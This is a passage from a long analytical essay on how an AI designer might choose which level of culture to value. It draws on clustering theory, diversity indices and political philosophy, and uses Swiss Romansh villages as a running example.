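In *Measures of Clustering Quality*, Ackerman and Ben-David argue that the impossibility comes largely from how Kleinberg framed the problem. They think his consistency condition demands too much. If the groups in a grouping become tighter and further apart, that grouping shouldn't get worse, but another might improve even more. They therefore look for a way to score groupings, and require only that such a change never lowers that grouping's score.

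One of their scores, called weakest link, divides the longest step needed to connect the members of any group by the shortest distance between groups. Lower scores are better. The three pairs score 1/15, or about 0.07, which is better than the two groups' score of 15/100, or 0.15. If the last pair moves away until it is 300 from its nearest neighbour, the three pairs still score 1/15, but the two groups now score better, at 15/300, or 0.05. Kleinberg's condition forbids this change in ranking. Ackerman and Ben-David's condition allows it, and the change seems a sensible response to the new distances.

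Ackerman and Ben-David prove that weakest link satisfies their versions of all three conditions, along with a rule that the villages' names must not affect the score. So it is possible to judge groupings in a principled way. But many scores satisfy these conditions, and the two admit that they can't formally define which ones are reasonable, because there is no agreed definition of a cluster.

Another of their scores, additive margin, subtracts each village's distance to the centre of its own group from its distance to the next nearest centre. It then divides the average of these differences by the average distance within groups. Higher is better on this score, and the three pairs again come out ahead, by about 44 to 10. The two scores can give conflicting results for a long chain of villages, because weakest link doesn't depend on how far apart the ends are.

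Weakest link also needs an extra rule for extreme groupings. Six separate villages would get a perfect score of 0, because no group has any internal links. Ackerman and Ben-David call a grouping trivial if everyone is alone or everyone is together, and their richness condition excludes both. Excluding them is reasonable for data analysis, but a designer choosing a level of culture can't assume that the village and humanity as a whole are the wrong answers.

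### Returning a tree

An algorithm could also avoid choosing between two groups and three by returning the whole tree of mergers. Carlsson and Mémoli (2010), in *Characterization, Stability and Convergence of Hierarchical Clustering Methods*, show that this changes Kleinberg's problem completely. They replace his conditions with three of their own:

1. Two villages on their own join when the permitted gap equals the distance between them.
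2. Bringing villages closer together never makes any of them join later.
3. No villages join at a gap smaller than the smallest distance in the data.

Exactly one method satisfies all three, and it is single linkage.

Single linkage is often a poor way to find cultures. Suppose a hundred villages lie along a road, each 1 away from the next on the dialect scale. People understand their neighbours, but people at opposite ends of the road may not understand each other at all. Single linkage joins all hundred at a gap of 1, just as it would if every village were 1 away from every other. Carlsson and Mémoli acknowledge this weakness and say that practitioners usually prefer other methods.

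One alternative, complete linkage, joins two groups only when the permitted gap reaches the largest distance between their members. This keeps the ends of a chain apart, but tiny changes in the data can alter the result. If three villages lie at 0, 1 and 2, Carlsson and Mémoli's version of the method joins all of them at a gap of 1, because the two shortest distances are tied. If the last village moves to 2.01, it doesn't join the other two until the gap reaches 2.01. A small survey error could therefore change whether an AI using this method treated a village as a separate culture.

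Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, stay closer to Kleinberg's original conditions. They find that infinitely many tree methods satisfy versions of those conditions, and that different methods can produce groups that can't appear together in one tree. But the methods agree on groups that are separated clearly enough. If a method must also reproduce any data that form a perfect tree, its tree has to include every group whose members are closer to each other than any of them is to an outsider.

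In the six villages, all three pairs pass this test. So does the group of four, whose members are at most 17 apart and at least 100 from the other two. Any of these stricter methods would therefore find both levels, which shows a designer that neither level is an accident of the method. But a designer who needs a single partition still has to cut the tree somewhere, and Kuroda and colleagues point out that Kleinberg's theorem applies to every rule for choosing where.

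### Choosing the level that lasts longest

A natural rule is to cut the tree at the grouping that persists over the widest range of permitted gaps. *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology* (2023) calls this the lifetime criterion and credits it to Jain and Law. The idea is that a real division should still be visible when we look a little more or less closely.

The result for the six villages depends on how we measure the range:

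| Grouping | Range of gaps | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 1 to 15 | 14 | 15 |
| A group of four and a pair | 15 to 100 | 85 | about 6.7 |

We find two cultures if we compare gaps by difference, but three if we compare them by ratio. This disagreement doesn't require carefully chosen numbers. If we change only the gap before the last pair, comparing by difference gives two groups once that gap exceeds 29, while comparing by ratio gives two only once it exceeds 225.

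Mathematicians have argued for using ratios in a related problem, deciding which loops in a cloud of points are significant. According to *Maximally Persistent Cycles in Random Geometric Complexes* (2015), a loop's physical size isn't necessarily the right measure of its importance, and using ratios is the same as measuring differences on a logarithmic scale. *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) gives an example in which a few outlying points create a large loop that ranks first by difference but not by ratio. The same example includes two loops of identical shape and different size, which receive equal scores only when ratios are used.

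These are good reasons to prefer ratios when size shouldn't matter, but the designer wanted to find out whether it should. Ratios give a small difference between villages the same weight as a proportionally larger difference between nations. A designer who thinks only large differences are worth protecting would measure by difference instead, and the algorithm can't show that this is a mistake.

Changing the distance scale can also change the winner, even if the designer always measures by difference. Suppose each extra point on the dialect scale means two villages lose 5% of the words they still share. A distance of 1 then means that 5% of their words differ, a distance of 15 means about 54%, and a distance of 100 means about 99%. On this new scale, the three pairs last for about 49 percentage points and the two groups for about 46. The villages still merge in the same order, so the tree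 is the same, but three cultures now win.

The two ends of the tree also cause problems. The stage with one group never ends, so it ranks first by either measure unless the designer excludes it. The stage with six separate villages begins at a gap of 0, so its ratio is infinite.

Carlsson and Mémoli (2008), in *Persistent Clustering and a Theorem of J. Kleinberg*, think that long-lasting groupings probably represent significant structure. But they don't expect there to be just one, and they consider what counts as "long" to be "problem dependent". They would give users the whole tree and let them choose the scale. That suits a biologist exploring data, but an AI's designer would still have to choose the level.

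Long-lasting groups aren't always the ones people are looking for. A standard set of flower measurements covers three species of iris, but *Clustering* (2022) reports that a popular program's lifetime rule selects two clusters. Real data may also have no grouping that is clearly the most stable. *Significance Mode Analysis (SigMA) for hierarchical structures* (2022), which looks for groups of young stars, notes that the separation between stable and unstable clusters becomes less apparent when there are many clusters. The same problem could arise with cultures, since the world has thousands of languages and far more villages.

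### Cutting at several levels

The designer can cut different branches of the tree at different heights. The program in the iris example can combine small groups from one branch with large groups from another. An AI that worked this way might protect single villages in a mountain region where every valley is different, and a whole province on a plain where people speak much the same way.

There is some evidence from physics that selecting groups from different levels works better than making a single cut. *Zeroth persistent homology of ground-state correlations at clean and disordered quantum transitions* (2026) compares both approaches with clusters that physicists had identified by another method. Those clusters form at scales that differ by orders of magnitude, so no single level contains them all. In the largest system, which had 257 clusters, a single-cut method kept only about ten groups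 and scored 0.22 for agreement. Selecting groups from different levels scored 0.43. Switching to a logarithmic measure of persistence changed the scores by less than 0.001, so the choice of measure doesn't always matter as much as it does for the six villages. But the physicists could check their results against a list of known clusters, and no such list exists for cultures.

The method that performed badly maximizes modularity, a common measure for finding communities in networks. Modularity is high when groups contain more links than one would expect if the links were random:

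Q = Σ [l/L − (d/2L)²]

Here L is the number of links in the whole network, l is the number inside a group, and d is the number of link-ends that belong to the group's members. Because L appears in the formula, the best way to divide one part of the network can depend on the size of the rest. The physicists Santo Fortunato and Marc Barthélemy showed in 2007 that modularity can therefore miss small communities, however obvious they are, a problem called the resolution limit.

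In a hypothetical ring of villages, each village has five families who all know each other, which makes ten links, and one more link connects each village to the next. With 20 villages, treating each one as a community gives a modularity of 0.859, and merging them into neighbouring pairs gives 0.855. With 30 villages, the figures are 0.876 and 0.888, so the pairs score higher. An AI that used modularity would stop counting Scuol as a separate community because there were more villages somewhere else.

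### The starting units

Somebody also has to decide what a clustering algorithm should cluster. If the designer starts with district averages, the distances between them depend on where the district borders run. Suppose four communes surround a lake and, going round the shore, 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% of their residents speak Romansh. If each district joins two communes with the same share, the districts average 90% and 10%. If the borders shift by one commune, both districts average 50%, and an algorithm would find no difference between them.

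Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Stan Openshaw and Peter Taylor demonstrated it in 1979 by comparing the share of people over 60 in Iowa with the Republican share of the vote. Across the state's 99 counties, the correlation was 0.35. They then combined the counties into six zones in several plausible ways, such as by congressional district or by urban and rural type. The correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.86, although the people and their votes were the same.

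An algorithm that starts with individuals avoids relying on district borders, but it would need the distance between each pair of people. That distance depends on the mix of traits, just as survey results do.

### Looking for the level where causes are clearest

Causal emergence offers a different rule, based on how a system changes rather than how similar its parts are. Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that a coarse description of a system can be better than a fine one if the causes it describes are more informative. They measure this with effective information, which is roughly how much a system's state reveals about what happens next when the system is put into each of its possible states equally often.

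Suppose a family speaks one of three Romansh idioms or German. The children of German speakers always speak German, while the children of Romansh speakers pick up any of the three idioms with equal probability. If we distinguish all four ways of speaking, the effective information is about 0.81 bits. If we distinguish only between Romansh and German, it is 1 bit, so Romansh is the better level. But if children always learn their own parents' idiom, the finer description has 2 bits and the coarser one still has 1, so the finer level is better. The measure is attractive because its choice of level depends on how people pass on their culture.

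Critics object that the comparison changes the mix of families as well as the level of description. In the finer description, we set a quarter of the families to German, and in the coarser one we set half. If we set half to German in both, and a sixth to each idiom, the finer description also has exactly 1 bit. The coarse level's apparent advantage came from the different mix. When the mix is the same, a coarse description can never be more informative than the fine one it summarizes, although it may be simpler.

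Even if the measure were sound, it would be a strange guide to what is worth protecting. A level scores well when its present state determines its future, so cultures that copy themselves exactly score higher than cultures whose young people experiment. An AI that protected the highest-scoring level and tried to keep its score high would be moving towards lock-in.

### Why trees fit cross-cutting cultures badly

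In a tree, any two groups must either be separate or have one inside the other. Cross-cutting cultures break this rule. For example, the Romansh group contains Scuol and mostly Catholic Surselva, while the Reformed group contains Scuol and the German-speaking Prättigau. The two groups overlap only in Scuol, so no tree can include both.

The groups an algorithm finds among these three places depend on how it weights language and church. If a difference in either adds 1 to the distance, Scuol is 1 away from both of the others, and single linkage joins all three at once without finding a Romansh group or a Reformed one. If language counts for slightly more, Scuol joins Surselva first, and the tree contains a Romansh group but no Reformed one. If church counts for slightly more, the tree contains a Reformed group but no Romansh one. An AI that took its list of cultures from such a tree could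 not notice the decline of a culture that the tree left out.

Some newer methods don't require groups to nest. *Analysing Multiscale Clusterings with Persistent Homology* covers sequences of groupings in which a coarser grouping can cut across a finer one. Each grouping still puts every place in exactly one group, so Scuol could be Romansh at one scale and Reformed at another, but not both at the same scale.

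A designer could instead build a separate tree for each kind of trait, such as one for language and one for religion. Scuol would then appear in both trees, and neither culture would hide the other. But the designer would have to decide which traits deserve a tree, and an algorithm that only receives distances cannot determine that a shared language matters more than a shared taste in cheese.

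## Do the reasons for valuing cultures favour one level?

A shared language seems to matter more than a shared taste in cheese, but explaining why requires a theory of what cultures are good for. Several such theories exist, and they favour different levels. One favours nations, another favours something closer to the village, and others lead back to individual people.

### Culture as a source of options

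Kymlicka values culture because it helps make people free. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that freedom means choosing among options, and that people depend on their culture to provide the options and make them meaningful. Becoming a pastor is an option for a child in Scuol because the village has a church and the child has learned what a pastor does.

The level then depends on how many options a culture has to provide. Kymlicka's unit, the "societal culture", covers the full range of human activity, from school and work to religion and leisure. Such a culture usually has its own territory, a common language and institutions that operate in that language. A village like Scuol is too small to offer every career from surgeon to judge. Humanity as a whole doesn't qualify either, because it has no common language or schools. That leaves groups roughly the size of a nation, including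 minority nations such as the French speakers of Quebec.

Romansh is a borderline case. It has a territory and some schools, but nearly all its speakers also speak German, and many need German for work. Kymlicka regards Switzerland as a state that contains several nations, so the country as a whole doesn't fit his idea of a societal culture either. The closest match is German-speaking Switzerland. An AI that relied only on his argument could conclude that Romansh speakers already have a societal culture and can do without Romansh, even though the argument is meant to defend minority rights.

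The philosopher Charles Taylor's view gives more support for valuing Romansh. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that people create value and meaning through language, and that these meanings originate in their linguistic community. A language would then matter even if nobody could train as a surgeon in it. But the Romansh idioms differ so much that it's unclear whether the relevant community is all Romansh speakers or only those who speak a particular idiom, such as Vallader.

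Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz describe a unit much like Kymlicka's in *National Self-Determination* (1990). They call it an "encompassing group" and give it six features:

- Its culture shapes many important parts of life.
- People who grow up in it take on its character.
- Members recognize each other as members.
- Membership matters to how they see themselves.
- They belong without having to achieve anything.
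- The group is too large for everyone to know everyone else.

The last of the six features excludes small villages. But none of the six requires a territory or a language, so a demanding religion could qualify even if its members lived in forty countries. A group with all six features can therefore be a cross-cutting culture, which Kymlicka's unit can hardly be.

The argument from options can also support two levels at once, because a minority nation and the larger nation around it may both provide options. Kymlicka suggests that the two can build their institutions in parallel at different scales. Bruce Robbins, in *What's left of cosmopolitanism?*, objects that a minority can control some things, such as foreign policy, only if the majority gives them up. Kymlicka's main examples, such as control over place names, are cultural powers, which are presumably easier to share.

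### People who draw on many cultures

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron accepts that options get their meaning from culture, but denies that they must all get it from the same culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he models the modern self on the novelist Salman Rushdie's image of a mixed one, and warns that real communities "do not come ready-packaged". A San Franciscan of Irish descent can eat Chinese food and listen to Verdi on a Japanese stereo. Children learn what heroes and villains are from the Bible, Roman myths and Grimms' fairy tales, which come from different places.

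If Waldron is right, the argument from options doesn't favour any level. People need plenty of cultural material, and it can come from a village, a profession or another continent. An AI that followed him would keep the material available but would have no reason to keep any particular group together.

Kymlicka replies that the fairy tales reached English-speaking children because somebody translated them, and they then became part of an English-language culture. Likewise, the San Franciscan probably orders the Chinese food in English and lives under American institutions. This seems right, but it shows only that people need some societal culture. To explain why they should be able to keep their own, Kymlicka has to add that changing cultures is slow and difficult, so nobody should have to do it.

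That burden falls mainly on people who have already grown up. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, gives the example of Yiddish newspapers in America. Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe had an interest in them, but their children grew up reading English and didn't miss them. Similarly, the villagers of Scuol who now depend on Vallader have a strong claim to keep using it, but this gives an AI much less reason to ensure that their grandchildren depend on it too. Kymlicka's argument therefore gives a reason to value a culture as a means to its members' freedom, but not as an end.

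People may also need cultures other than their own. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues against Kymlicka that people can fully evaluate their values only if they can compare them with those of other cultures. Heyd attributes to the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh the related view that even a culture one could never join can reveal the limits of one's own. Both arguments are reasons to value contrast between cultures, which could exist at almost any level. For example, a Catholic villager could find it in a neighbouring Reformed village or on a trip to Japan.

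The political theorist Chandran Kukathas goes further than Waldron. In his view, only individuals ultimately matter, and cultural groups are associations that people form, leave and reshape, often in response to politics. He thinks these groups have no claims beyond those of their members. Members may live by any customs they accept, as long as they are free to leave. An AI that followed this view would protect freedom of association and accept whatever cultures resulted, at whatever level people formed them.

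But nobody chooses their first language. Parents choose it for them, partly based on what schools and employers use. Kymlicka points out that a state can do without an official church but has to run its schools in some language. A capable AI teaching the children of Scuol would likewise have to speak to them in Vallader or German, and either choice would affect which associations they formed later.

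### Culture as an inheritance that has to adapt

Hanson's case for variety concerns the survival of whole societies. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he calls cultural evolution humanity's superpower, because people inherit practices that worked for others. But the process is crude and often goes wrong. A few centuries ago these failures did limited damage, because there were hundreds of thousands of peasant communities, each with its own culture. They lived close to starvation and faced plagues and invasions, so a community that adopted too many bad practices lost out to its neighbours.

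Hanson thinks this selection has nearly stopped. The peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, then to a single elite culture that spans the world. Large cultures are now few, rich and mostly at peace, so they rarely die. Their values still change quickly, and he calls a change "drift" if neither selection nor an inherited programme for responding to circumstances explains it. Any one change might be good or bad, but he expects a thousand unchecked changes to do harm overall.

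An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 makes the role of variety precise. Let z measure how well a culture suits its conditions, and let w measure how much it grows or shrinks in a generation. The change in the average is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

where a bar marks an average and Δz is how much a single culture changes. The first term is selection, which is positive when better-suited cultures grow faster. The second is change within cultures, including drift.

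For example, suppose two villages of equal size score 4 and 6. In one generation, the better-suited village grows by 20%, the other shrinks by 20%, and drift lowers both scores by 0.1. Selection raises the average by 0.2 and drift lowers it by 0.1, so it goes from 5 to 5.1. If the villages had already merged into one culture with a score of 5, selection would have no effect, and drift would lower the score to 4.9.

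It would also fall to 4.9 if an AI kept both villages at their original size. Selection works only if cultures can fail, so an AI that rescued every declining village would stop it as completely as a world monoculture does. Hanson's argument therefore supports having many small cultures, but doesn't justify preserving any particular one.

Hanson's comparison with companies helps clarify which level is at issue. He says that smaller cultures exist within larger ones, and that selection is still strong among firms. Most innovation in industry comes from better firms replacing worse ones rather than from firms improving. Firms are also about the size of the communities in which people evolved, and their managers have the money and power to fix a bad culture. Even so, firm cultures usually decay. His host, who has led two corporate turnarounds, guesses that perhaps a third of turnarounds succeed,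 and Hanson suspects the share is lower.

Competition between firms can only select for traits that differ between firms, such as how they run meetings. If every firm in a country belongs to a society with the same views on marriage, bankruptcies can't select for or against those views. In Price's equation, the selection term for such a trait is zero. Hanson therefore needs the smallest level at which groups can differ in their deepest values and one group can fail without causing the others to fail. A peasant village once met both conditions, but Scuol probably doesn't, because it shares its laws, schools and television with so many other places.

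Hanson also thinks that only some cultural differences count. He uses the literary scholar Stanley Fish's phrase "boutique multiculturalism" for people who enjoy foreign food and holidays but reject foreign values about gender, family or religion. So an AI that kept five versions of the fable of the fox and the crow in circulation would do almost nothing to address his worry.

One objection is that selection doesn't need cultures to die, because ideas compete too. Slavery lost its legitimacy in many countries whose populations survived. If ideas are what selection acts on, a single large culture with plenty of internal argument could adapt well. Hanson could answer that people adopt ideas they find attractive, and an attractive idea can shrink the society that adopts it. He sees falling birth rates as an example. The world monoculture may also be less permanent than he thinks. Catholic Europe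 was fairly uniform until printing and the Reformation divided it, and online communities may be growing apart now, although their members still live under the same national laws.

It is also unclear from whose standpoint drift is bad. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* discusses a talk in which Hanson predicted that the Amish and Mennonites, who double in number every twenty years, could dominate within a few centuries. At that rate, a population grows about 1,000-fold in two centuries. He expected the world to become less liberal and innovation to slow down. But if better-adapted cultures replace liberal ones, selection is working as it should, and the loss is bad only for someone who already values what liberal societies have produced.

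A commenter below the post, apparently Hanson, accepts most of this. He writes that people value things about their own culture, as some Romans did, and that the outside view is meant to show them the threat. Another commenter adds that the fall of such a global culture would harm people almost everywhere.

This reply changes which level of culture the AI should value. An AI that cared about selection itself would want thousands of small cultures and would let the weak ones die out. One that shared Hanson's regret would try to save modern liberal civilization, which is about the largest culture there is. The two goals are compatible only if experiments in small communities help the large culture correct itself. Hanson's account of firms suggests that this kind of learning is possible but unreliable.

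### Variety for its own sake

Some people think that a world with many cultures is better than a uniform one even if nobody is freer or better adapted as a result. Baum and Owe (2024), in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, test this intuition by imagining that the universe is about to end and that humanity can save three objects in an indestructible capsule. They would rather save a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups, though nobody will ever see what is saved. To remove any connection with human history, they then imagine three kinds of object that have never existed before, and still prefer one of each. They conclude that variety has some value in itself.

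Variety is a property of a group, not of its individual members. So someone who values cultures for their variety values the differences between Romansh culture and others, and values Romansh culture itself only because it contributes to those differences. If Romansh culture died out and an equally unusual one took its place, the world would be just as varied.

Baum and Owe also imagine a box that maximizes the diversity of whatever is put inside it. If humanity went in, everyone might end up speaking a common language and a second language that nobody else spoke. There would be billions of these second languages, most of them new, and none would have a community. Baum and Owe lean towards thinking that more diversity is better in such cases, as long as nothing else gets worse, but they don't trust their intuitions about large amounts of diversity.

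The philosopher Neil Levy imagines an "assimilation machine" that painlessly turns willing members of a disadvantaged minority into members of the majority. He thinks losing the minority's culture would be bad even if its former members were better off. But the world has thousands of cultures, and losing one barely reduces the total variety, so variety can't fully explain the regret. This suggests that people also value something else about cultures.

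Attachment better explains why people value particular cultures. *Cultural Success* cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's observation that being attached to something generally involves wanting it to flourish and last. This reason favours whichever level of culture people feel attached to. Solèr's remark that Romansh speakers identify more with their home town would favour the village, but a devout member of the Reformed church might feel more attached to the church.

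In *Valuing Diversity*, Livermore (2024) locates the value in people's experiences. He asks us to choose between many space colonies, all founded by copies of the same million people, and fewer colonies with different founders. He thinks there is some reason to prefer the varied colonies, even if the copied ones contain more total well-being and their inhabitants don't mind being copies. On this view, lost languages and religions matter because they were ways of experiencing the world.

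Livermore sees that such a theory needs a level. Imagine three people, Abe, Betty and Caleb, who each have three experiences:

| | Abe | Betty | Caleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Y | X, Z, Z |
| World 2 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

Both worlds contain each experience three times, so they are equally varied if we count experiences. If we count lives, only World 1 has any variety. Livermore adds that Abe, Betty and Caleb could just as well be towns. He prefers to count lives, because a life has clear boundaries and a single experience is hard to separate from the rest.

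So Livermore's theory favours the individual level. If Romansh speakers scattered across Switzerland, variety between villages would fall immediately, but variety between lives might not change for years. An AI that followed Livermore would object only once the scattered speakers' lives became more like everyone else's. It would also have no special reason to preserve existing cultures, since he allows that new species or conscious machines could add variety too.

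Heyd doubts that variety can settle which level of culture to value, because any claim about diversity raises the question "diversity *of what*?" One supermarket may stock more kinds of soup while another stocks more brands of fewer kinds, and neither offers more variety in any absolute sense. For cultures, he distinguishes variety within a society from variety across the world. More of one can mean less of the other, as with variance within and between countries.

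People who value cultural variety often compare it with biodiversity, which seems to have a natural unit, the species. Heyd thinks the comparison is misleading. Conservationists want to save the panda as a species, and few of them defend an individual panda's right to its traditional way of life. With cultures, the claims come from people who have interests and can change their minds. Awe at species that took millions of years to evolve doesn't transfer easily to cultures, which people made and may decide to abandon. Even in biology, someone has to choose between variety within a habitat and variety between habitats.

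Cultural variety probably deserves only a small weight, whatever level of culture is chosen. Baum and Owe differ on how small. One would use variety only to break ties between otherwise equally good outcomes, and the other would give up a little of something else for it. Livermore considers a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, uniform one. Valuing variety favours saving the small group, but he accepts that equal respect for persons may well override it. If an AI made the decision, the choice of level would make this case even more troubling. A patient from Scuol has a rare culture if the AI compares languages and a common one if it compares continents, and her chance of getting the medicine shouldn't depend on which comparison the AI makes.

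### Counting only well-integrated agents

Another way to find the right level is to ask which things are agents. One proposal for AI alignment tries to identify whom a powerful system should serve without first describing human values. It would count a unit as an agent if it can do enough computation and its parts work together towards shared ends. When qualifying units are nested, only the largest counts. The computation threshold excludes single cells, and the preference for the largest unit stops the AI from treating the two halves of a brain as separate agents.

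The threshold rests on an argument like the anthropic principle, the idea that observers can only find themselves in a universe that permits observers. Only beings with enough computing power can ask how to align an AI. Beings with much more would already have built machines that improve themselves, so the problem would look different to them. Whoever asks the question is therefore likely to fall within a narrow band of ability. Societies ask it, since no single brain could do so alone, but societies are only loosely unified. The proposal therefore bases the threshold on how capable a society's members must be, and applies it to them.

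Companies fail the test because they are too loosely organised. Even if a chief executive repeats the strategy all year, teams may follow it inconsistently. Cultures are organised even more loosely, since the people of Scuol disagree about ski lifts and schools, Romansh speakers disagree about spelling, and nobody can speak for Europe. Under the test, therefore, no culture at any level from Scuol to Europe counts, but the people who live there do.

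This is a welcome answer to the question of whom an AI should serve. Many people would be alarmed if an AI treated corporations' interests as mattering most, and a culture that could overrule its members would be no better. But the proposal isn't independent evidence for favouring individuals, because it was designed to identify people correctly. Another problem is that young children might fall below its threshold and supercomputers might exceed it.

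People can value the survival of a painting, which isn't an agent, so they can also value the survival of a culture even if cultures aren't agents. The proposal that cultures aren't agents would refute only the view that a culture has interests of its own, beyond those of its members. If we accept the proposal, an AI can't consult a culture about its future and has to ask people.

Integration would also be a dangerous standard for deciding which cultures to protect. A sect that punishes dissent would score higher than Switzerland because it acts as a unit far more reliably. If technology ever let a group's members think and act as one, only the group, and not its members, would count under the rule about the largest unit.

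### Holding several reasons at once

Suppose an AI has a budget for supporting cultures in Graubünden. Kymlicka's argument suggests spending it on schools and jobs that let people live a full life in Romansh. Hanson's argument suggests helping dissatisfied people found new communities with unusual values, and letting some of those communities fail. Someone who cares about variety might fund the way of life least like any other, even if it has only a few dozen followers. Under the integration rule, the AI should ask the residents, but the rule doesn't specify what to buy.

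A person can accept all of these reasons without contradiction, because they concern different things and don't have to favour the same level. But that person must still decide how much weight to give each reason, which matters most when a community is dying. If one of the new communities loses most of its members, Hanson's argument favours letting it end, while Kymlicka's gives the remaining members a claim to support, at least until they can live well somewhere else. A sensible compromise would be to help them move, record what they knew, and let the community close.

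However, a designer who chooses a level for one reason and then protects it as if another reason applied is being inconsistent. For example, a designer who picks nations because they give people options can't also tell the AI to preserve each nation for its own sake. Once a nation's members have another culture that serves them equally well, the reason for choosing nations no longer supports preserving their original one.

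## Could an AI value every level at once?

A designer who sees some value in villages, regions and nations might hope to avoid choosing between them by having the AI value them all. The simplest scheme gives one point to every culture at every level. A nation with five regions and 50 villages scores 1 + 5 + 50 = 56, while a nation with one region and two villages scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

It's hard to believe that the first nation has 14 times as much culture as the second. In the second nation, the region and the nation contain the same people, so the scheme counts one culture twice. Officials could also raise the first nation's score to 156 by dividing each of its 50 villages in half and counting the halves as a further level, even though nobody's culture would have changed.

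One repair is to give each person a single point and divide it among her cultures. The woman in Scuol might contribute a fifth of a point each to her village, Vallader, Romansh, Switzerland and Europe. Subdividing a culture no longer raises the total, because the total always equals the population. But for the same reason, the total wouldn't fall if every Romansh speaker switched to German.

Another repair is to give each level one point per nation and divide it equally among the cultures at that level. A village in the first nation then gets 1/50 of a point and a village in the second gets half a point, even if the two villages are almost identical. Neither repair accounts for how much the cultures differ.

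### Counting cultures by how different they are

Ecologists have the same problem when they count species. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity*, complain that the usual indices rate six species of barnacle as highly as six dramatically different species. Their own measure is a similarity-sensitive diversity, which counts near-identical groups as little more than one. It uses the share pᵢ of the population that belongs to each group, and the similarity Zᵢⱼ of each pair of groups, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The general formula is

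D = [Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1)]^(1/(1 − q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is the average similarity between a member of group i and a person picked at random. Leinster and Cobbold call it the group's ordinariness. The formula averages ordinariness over the whole population and takes the reciprocal, so a population of very ordinary groups gets a low score. The designer also chooses q, which can be 0 or any positive number (q = 1 needs a slightly different formula). Small groups get a lot of weight when q is low and very little when it is high.

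At q = 2 the formula is simpler:

D = 1 / Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The sum is the average similarity of two people picked at random. A score of 3 means the population is as varied as three groups of equal size with nothing in common.

Suppose two wholly different cultures each have half the population. Two random people share a culture half the time, so the average similarity is 0.5 and the score is 2. Then one culture splits into equal halves that are 90% similar. A count of cultures would rise to 3. The formula gives about 2.67 if we ignore the similarity between the halves, and about 2.05 if we include it.

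This removes most of the reward for subdividing. If the halves were identical, the score would stay at 2. If a world contained only Scuol and an AI founded a thousand copies of it, each 99% similar to the others, the score would rise from 1 to about 1.01. The measure also reduces the lock-in that comes from a fixed list of cultures, because merging two very similar idioms barely lowers the score.

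The measure can include every level at once because the similarities can reflect the whole hierarchy. *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (2015) explains that biologists can derive similarities from a taxonomic tree. For cultures, two villages in the same region would be more similar than two in different regions. The table shows the score at q = 2 for the nation with 50 villages, assuming that the villages have equal populations and each region has ten of them.

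| Similarity within a region | Similarity between regions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.72 |

The first row counts only villages, the second only regions and the third only the nation. The last row gives some weight to all three levels. With a similarity of 0.9 between its two villages, the smaller nation scores 1.05, so the comparison is now 1.72 to 1.05 instead of 56 to 4.

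The designer doesn't have to group people first. Biologists can't easily sort gut microbes into species, so Leinster and Cobbold apply the measure to them by comparing their DNA directly. An AI could likewise compare random pairs of people. Kleinberg's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns methods that must return a single grouping.

Researchers already use the measure in computing. *The Leinster-Cobbold diversity index as a criterion for sub-clustering* (2025) uses it to find the most diverse cluster in a dataset, which is then the one to split further. An AI could look more closely at a region in the same way if its villages differed a lot. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) applies it to the places that appear in AI-generated images. (It states that ignoring similarity always makes the number smaller, but the example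 above shows the opposite.)

### The choice of level becomes a choice of similarities

The designer who sets the similarities still chooses a level, as the first three rows of the table show. Leinster and Cobbold concede there is "no canonical way" to set them. They consider this an advantage, because diversity depends on which characteristics one cares about.

They compare, for example, butterflies in a rainforest's canopy with those nearer the ground. The canopy looks at least as diverse at every q if they treat all species as wholly different. When they give species of the same genus a similarity of 0.5, a number they chose arbitrarily, the lower layer looks more diverse for any q above about 1.

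The score for cultures likewise depends on which traits are listed. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) suggests defining the similarity of two species as the share of listed traits on which they agree. If two villages agree on none of 20 traits, their similarity is 0, and a population split equally between them scores 2. If we add 20 traits that all human groups share, such as cooking food and naming children, the similarity rises to 0.5 and the score falls to 1.33, though neither village has changed.

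If the designer has distances instead of traits, Leinster and Cobbold suggest converting them to similarities with Z = e^(−ud), where d is the distance and u sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The six villages at 0, 1, 16, 17, 117 and 118 on the dialect scale count as about 4.4 cultures if u is 1, 2.8 if it is 0.1, and 1.5 if it is 0.01. So u, much like the permitted gap in a clustering algorithm, affects how many cultures are counted.

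How much a small culture matters depends on q. If Romansh speakers were 0.5% of the Swiss population and everyone else belonged to one wholly different culture, the country would score 2 at q = 0 but only 1.01 at q = 2. If Romansh culture disappeared, either score would fall to 1, a loss of half the variety at q = 0 but only 1% at q = 2. Leinster and Cobbold recommend plotting the score for every q instead of choosing one. This helps an ecologist compare two forests, but an AI deciding whether to fund a school needs a single answer, and the curves for its two options may cross, in which case the option that scores higher depends on q.

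A more serious problem is that the score can rise when a culture disappears. Scuol shares its language with Surselva and its church with the Prättigau. Suppose the three places have equal populations, and sharing either a language or a church makes two places 50% similar. Together they score 1.8 at q = 2. If the people of Scuol split equally between the other two places and adopted their ways, two wholly different cultures would remain and the score would rise to 2. An AI trying to increase this kind of diversity would have a reason to let Scuol's culture disappear, because its similarity to the other two lowers the score.

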